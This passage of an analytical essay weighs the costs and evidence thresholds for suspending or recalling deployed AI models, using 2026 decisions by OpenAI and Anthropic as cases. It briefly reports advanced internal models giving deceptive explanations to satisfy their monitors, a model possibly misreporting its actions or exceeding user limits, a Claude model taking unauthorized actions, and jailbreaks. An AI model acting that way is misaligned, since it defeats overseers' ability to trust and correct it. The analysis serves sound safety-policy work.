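Reproducing a failure also does not show how much harm it will do. Fazl Barez, who leads an AI governance programme at Oxford, warned in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. He added that training a model to do better on the test it failed does not necessarily remove the cause of the failure.

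Test results may become harder to trust. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported the worries of more than two dozen sources in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. According to Daily Sabah's summary of her report, *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, the most advanced internal systems give deceptive explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. If so, a clean result is weaker evidence that a model is safe. The sources are anonymous, and some think the problem can be fixed.

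Ambiguous evidence delays a withdrawal when the person who decides what it means has more to lose from stopping than from carrying on, but it does not always cause delay. In June, officials and Anthropic read the same finding in opposite ways, and the officials had the model taken down the day after companies began calling them.

### Patching instead of stopping

A provider rarely has to choose between stopping a model and doing nothing. It can block one type of request, send risky requests to another model or switch off a feature. Suppose a restriction costs c and removes a share r of the harm. It is worth adding when prH exceeds c. Once it is in place, a full stop prevents only the harm that remains, so it pays only if

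p > (C − c) / ((1 − r)H)

In an invented example, a full stop costs $100 million, a filter costs $5 million, and the flaw, if real, would do $500 million of harm. If the filter were not an option, a full stop would be worth its cost once the probability that the flaw is real exceeded 20 percent.

| Harm the filter removes | Threshold for adding the filter | Threshold for a full stop after adding it |
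|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.1% | Above 100%: never stop |
| 60% | 1.7% | 47.5% |
| 30% | 3.3% | 27% |

The filter is almost always worth adding, but it weakens the case for a full stop. How much it does so depends on the share of harm it removes, which the provider usually estimates itself. A provider that believes its filter removes 90 percent of the harm will never stop the model. If the filter really removes 30 percent, the provider should stop the model at 27 percent.

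The FAA made this kind of mistake after the Lion Air crash, when it overestimated how reliably pilots would carry out its procedure. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5 blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, but r depends on every jailbreak attackers might find. So the option to patch makes minor flaws cheaper to deal with, but it may delay the response to a serious one.

### The cost of waiting

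Early withdrawal is often cheaper than late withdrawal, because use of a successful model grows. Suppose a suspension would cost $30 million now and $120 million in three months, and a real flaw would do $60 million of harm in between. Compared with the harm alone, stopping now pays only if the flaw is at least 50 percent likely. But if the flaw is real, the provider will have to suspend the model later anyway and pay the $120 million as well. Stopping now then pays when

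p > 30 / (60 + 120), or about 17 percent

A provider that looks ahead should therefore act on much weaker evidence than one that considers only the next three months. This assumes that a real flaw will become public and force a suspension. An executive who thinks the flaw may never become public, or that a patch will fix it in time, has less reason to act early. The calculation also leaves out what the provider learns by keeping the model running while it investigates, and that information is a reason to wait a little if the harm builds slowly.

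### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Both companies gave up money for safety in 2026. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not met its safety standards in internal tests (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). The tests had raised doubts about whether the model would stay within the limits its users set and accurately report what it had done. OpenAI confirmed the decision a day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have attracted the most attention.

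Anthropic went further on 30 November, 11 days after its shares began trading. It moved the start of pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, from November to January, and paused the general release of new advanced models. Amodei promised to wait longer if the company was not satisfied by January. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic held back some launches because its safeguards against misuse were not strong enough (Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*).

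The six-week delay might cost billions. Anthropic's revenue grew 47 percent in the third quarter, to about $17 billion. If all that growth came from new models, and the delay pushed it back by six weeks, revenue in a similar quarter would be about 16 percent, or $2.8 billion, lower. The real loss is probably far smaller, because other products keep selling and demand would grow anyway. But even a tenth of $2.8 billion would exceed the $0.2 billion a provider might lose by suspending one popular model for 19 days. Lost sales alone would probably not stop a company that accepts such delays from withdrawing a single model.

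Sceptics doubt that the delay cost much. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic's October prospectus had already disclosed that the company delayed pretraining of a new model by more than a month, and nobody outside the company knew the original start date. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reported the same disclosure, along with a warning that such pauses could delay revenue and leave Anthropic behind competitors. The products customers were paying for arrived on schedule, including Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Tech Trenches accepts that the delay was real, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

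A longer delay earlier in the year is harder to dismiss. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted by Tech Trenches. Four months matters in an industry where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay also didn't take away anything customers already had.

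These decisions are weak evidence of how a company would handle a recall, because nobody has built a product on an unreleased model. No customer loses work, pays to switch or complains to a senator, and the company does not have to admit that something it sold was dangerous. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's in London, compared releasing GPT-6.1 Astra with selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Most people would agree that a carmaker should not sell that car. General Motors faced the harder decision of what to do about cars already on the road, and took about a decade to make it.

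The decisions are still useful evidence about how the companies work. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra despite the test results, it would have been hard to believe that it would recall a model its customers depended on. Because it held Astra back, such a recall remains believable. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic also had product teams stop developing new features while about 150 engineers worked on security, reliability and privacy. A company that has already paused some of its own work may find it easier to withdraw a product.

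Daily Sabah reports that some employees at both companies fear executives will put profit ahead of safety. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company may hold back releases even when that is costly.

### Recalls of models in use

There is no well-documented case of a provider voluntarily shutting off, for safety reasons, a model that many businesses depended on. KTVU's timeline for July to September lists break-ins by models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and one cancelled release, but no recall. The lack of a recall was not necessarily wrong. Anthropic's models were running without their usual safeguards as part of a test, Axios reported, so the versions customers used were less dangerous.

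The closest cases involve consumer products, or only part of a service. OpenAI replaced a sycophantic version of GPT-4o within days in 2025, but its users had another version throughout. In February 2024 Google stopped Gemini from making images of people after it produced historically inaccurate ones, but kept the rest of the service running. In January 2021 the South Korean company Scatter Lab shut down its companion chatbot, Lee Luda, about three weeks after launch, when it had more than 750,000 users. The company did so because the bot had made hateful remarks about minorities and people objected to the use of private messages to train it. Few if any businesses relied on Lee Luda.

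In June 2026 Amodei reportedly resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, although the model was three days old and had a good fallback. This is weaker evidence than it seems that providers wait too long, because Anthropic thought the jailbreak did almost no additional harm. A company that sincerely believed H was close to zero would have refused however little the withdrawal cost.

There may also have been few recalls because no known flaw has been serious enough to justify one. Companies have run large parts of their business on these models for only two or three years, but a serious flaw can become apparent in that time, as the 737 MAX's did after less than two years in service.

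### Measures that would lower the price

Providers, customers and regulators can change the terms in the formulas before anyone finds a flaw. In the table, f is the share of a model's value that users recover through fallbacks, and S is the one-off cost of switching to them.

| Measure | What it changes | Where it has been tried |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Keeps C small while p is most uncertain | Mythos 5, limited to selected organizations |
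| Triggers set beforehand | Fixes the threshold before b and a can distort it | Trading halts on stock exchanges |
| Earlier versions kept ready | Raises f from the first day and lowers S | Airbus A320, GPT-4o |
| Tested fallbacks | Raises f in the first days and brings S forward | The State Department's chatbot |
| Continuity rules | Raises f for critical users | Banks in the EU and Britain |
| Insurance and compensation | Changes b and a, but not C | Product recalls, poultry farming |

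Staged release is already common. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic release some models to selected partners first. This lets testers find frequent faults while few people depend on the model, but they are likely to miss rare ones. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in n requests, testers need about 3n requests. For a fault that occurs once in 10 million, that is 30 million requests, or a month if the partners send a million a day. Trusted partners also do not behave like attackers. Access limits can fail too. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorized group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it in April.

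**Triggers set beforehand** establish what evidence will lead a company to suspend a model, so that nobody has to argue about the price during a crisis. They also make a suspension less alarming to investors, who can see that the company followed a rule. US exchanges halt trading when the S&P 500 index falls 7 percent in a day, as they did four times in March 2020. China introduced a stricter version in January 2016, but regulators dropped it after it closed the market early twice in its first four days.

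A poorly chosen trigger for withdrawing an AI model could fail in the same way. In its June statement, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a rule that withdraws a model after any jailbreak would withdraw every model. A better trigger might be a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities.

The companies have published little of this kind for models already on sale. Anthropic set criteria that reassigned teams had to meet before returning to their old work, but whether training restarts in January depends on the company's own judgment. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions (Fortune (2026)). Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block both commercial releases and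 internal training, according to Mathur. That power would help most before release, when stopping is cheap.

Someone outside the company also has to be able to check whether a trigger has been met. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts with access similar to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside the company this autumn, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to Tech Trenches. Those redactions concerned a report on the speed of AI research, and a company would have even more reason to withhold evidence that could shut down its best-selling product.

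**Keeping earlier versions available** gives users a fallback they already know. Customers sometimes switch back on their own. Tech Trenches reports going back from Opus 4.6 to 4.5 after finding that the newer model had stopped following instructions. But running old versions takes computers that providers would rather use for new ones, and each old version has its own weaknesses.

Going back to an earlier version of a model helps only if the flaw appeared after that version. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones, and Amodei wants a law that would make companies wait 60 to 90 days. The waits are meant to keep AI from improving itself without human control, but they would also give testers time to find a flaw before it spread to the next model. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic would know whether the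 company had kept to the 14 days.

A tested fallback is worth much more to a large customer than to a small one. Suppose a firm loses $5,000 a day without its model, and a tested fallback would get it running again after one day instead of ten. The fallback would save it $45,000 in a suspension. If keeping the fallback tested costs $20,000 a year, it is worth the money only if the firm expects a suspension in at least 44 percent of years. A firm that loses $100,000 a day would save $900,000, so the same expense would be worthwhile if it expected a suspension in about 2 percent of years. Small firms will therefore often go without a tested fallback, which is reasonable. Since 1 percent of businesses bring in 80 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, preparing a few hundred large customers would cut the cost of a suspension more than any campaign aimed at everyone.

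**Continuity rules** require this preparation of firms whose failure would hurt other people. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to have tested plans for leaving any technology supplier that supports a critical function. British regulators require banks to set a limit on how long each important service can be down and show that they can stay within it. Both rules would normally cover a bank's use of a hosted model, though neither was written for AI. The plans may not help if every bank names the same substitute, which might not have enough computers for all of them or might have the same flaw.

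**Insurance and compensation** shift losses between parties, so their effect depends on who pays. If a provider had to compensate its customers for a suspension, as Boeing compensated airlines, b would rise and the provider would wait longer. Insurance for the provider would lower b. Insurers should be able to cover a withdrawal even if none will cover a catastrophe, because they can estimate the most that a few weeks of lost sales could cost. Companies in other industries already buy insurance for product recalls.

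Governments have also used compensation to encourage early reporting. When bird flu reaches a poultry farm, the US Department of Agriculture pays the farmer for birds it orders destroyed but not for those that have already died of the disease, so a farmer who reports late receives less. A fund for AI could similarly pay providers and critical customers part of their losses if the withdrawal came soon after the first credible evidence. But a provider that expected to be paid would have less reason to test its models carefully before release. The department faced a similar problem with farmers, and now requires farms that have had an outbreak to pass a biosecurity audit before it will compensate them for another.
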